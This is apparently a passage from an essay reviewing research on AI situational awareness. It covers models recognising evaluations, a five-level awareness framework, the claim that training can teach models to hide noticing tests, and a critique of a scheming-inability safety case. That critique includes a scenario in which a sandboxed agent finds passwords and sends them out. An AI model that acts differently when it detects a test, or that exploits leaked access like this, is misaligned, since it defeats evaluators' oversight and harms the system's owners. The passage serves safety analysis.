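In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans trained models on pairs of invented facts, such as who someone's spouse is and where that spouse was born. When the two facts came from separate documents, the models could combine them only by writing out intermediate steps. This is less of an obstacle now that leading models routinely reason at length before they answer.

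Models can also draw conclusions about themselves. For *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to choose risky options in economic decisions, using examples that never described the choices as risky. The model then described itself as risk-seeking. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

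Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. These models had all read a great deal about AI, so the experiments show how well a model can connect clues to what it already knows, but not how much it could work out in a world where nobody had ever mentioned AI.

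### Whether better reasoning brings self-knowledge

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, argue that developers can't improve a model's logical reasoning without also making it better at working out its own situation. They divide situational awareness into five levels and link each step up to a kind of reasoning:

| Level | What the system can do | Reasoning needed to reach it |
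|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-recognition | Identify itself as an AI | Starting point |
| 2. Context recognition | Tell a test from real use | Induction: finding patterns in many cases |
| 3. Training awareness | Understand how its training and rewards shaped it | Abduction: finding the best explanation |
| 4. Strategic awareness | Work out how its answers affect its future | Deduction: drawing out what must follow |
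| 5. Self-modelling | Predict its own behaviour and limitations | All three together |

They consider current leading models solidly at level 1 and starting to reach level 2, and they place the serious danger at levels 4 and 5.

The argument is that rules of logic apply to every subject, so a model can use the same rules to reason about metals and about itself. Methods that improve reasoning in general, such as training a model to work through problems step by step, strengthen abilities it uses for every subject. So if a model already has some true beliefs about itself, better reasoning will let it draw more conclusions from them.

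The first step is correct, but little follows from it about what a system will learn to do. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (2022) that people and language models both reason more accurately when a logical conclusion fits what they already believe. A model can therefore get better at arguments about metals without improving equally at arguments about itself. The second step is plausible for today's general training methods. But Sahoo and colleagues conclude that no general method could provably avoid the problem, mainly because existing methods contain no such filter.

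One of their examples also shows why better logic need not produce more self-knowledge. A model reasons that its conversation is probably a safety test because the questions are becoming more sensitive, as they do in such tests. They present this as deduction, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because ordinary conversations can escalate too. Suppose 1 conversation in 100 is a test, and 80 per cent of tests escalate compared with 5 per cent of ordinary conversations. An escalating conversation has only a 14 per cent chance of being a test. A better reasoner would be less confident than a careless one, though it would also know which further clues to look for.

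Sahoo and colleagues suggest that improvements in the three kinds of reasoning multiply one another. If each improves by a proportion δ, awareness rises in proportion to

(1 + δ)³ − 1

Improving each of the three kinds by 10 per cent would give a total increase of 33 per cent, compared with 30 per cent from improving a single kind by 30 per cent, so for small improvements the extra danger is slight. Doubling all three would give an increase of 700 per cent, compared with 300 per cent from improving a single kind by 300 per cent. The formula is a proposal that nobody has fitted to measurements of real models.

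The most important assumption for narrow AI is that the system already has some beliefs about itself. AlphaZero could search chess positions far more deeply and still learn nothing about its training, because it has no such beliefs to start from. An agent in a sealed simulation, or simbox, has many, but they are mistaken, such as that it was born in a village and will die there. Reasoning better from those beliefs would make it a better farmer or doctor long before it led to the idea of a reward signal.

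Sahoo and colleagues reply that keeping material about AI out of training isn't enough, because a model can pick up the missing beliefs while it is being used. Their argument is convincing for a system that works in the real world, as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* and the "core of generality" objection both suggest. In a sealed simulation, it depends on what information the simulated world accidentally reveals.

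It is difficult to check whether a model has reached a given level. Training that discourages a model from mentioning that it is in a test may teach it to keep quiet while it still notices. Sahoo and colleagues propose measuring all five levels before and after any training meant to improve reasoning, with questions that look like ordinary use. This would also test their theory directly, because if a model's reasoning improved a good deal and its awareness stayed the same, the link between the two would be weaker than they think. They accept that partial measures, such as limiting a model's access to information about itself, may still delay such awareness.

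### Harm without situational awareness

An agent that doesn't understand its situation can still be dangerous if its surroundings make up for what it doesn't know. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that a misaligned AI would need both situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, and that the model lacked at least one of them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found the claim that an AI would need both poorly supported. A prompt may contain information that the model would otherwise have to work out, and a leaked password or an account with too many permissions may give it access that it would otherwise need stealth to obtain.

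In one of their scenarios, a researcher tests an agent in a sandbox but mistakenly gives it a powerful account and an open internet connection. The agent searches what it can reach, finds passwords and sends them outside. Barrett and colleagues say the agent would need skill in computer security and long-term planning, and that knowledge of its own situation would help but not be necessary. A system that knows only chemistry would lack those skills too. But if a company connected the enzyme system's printout directly to a machine that makes proteins, and put the proteins into a recycling plant without further checks, the system could release the enzyme that breaks down water pipes without knowing that pipes, people or computers exist.
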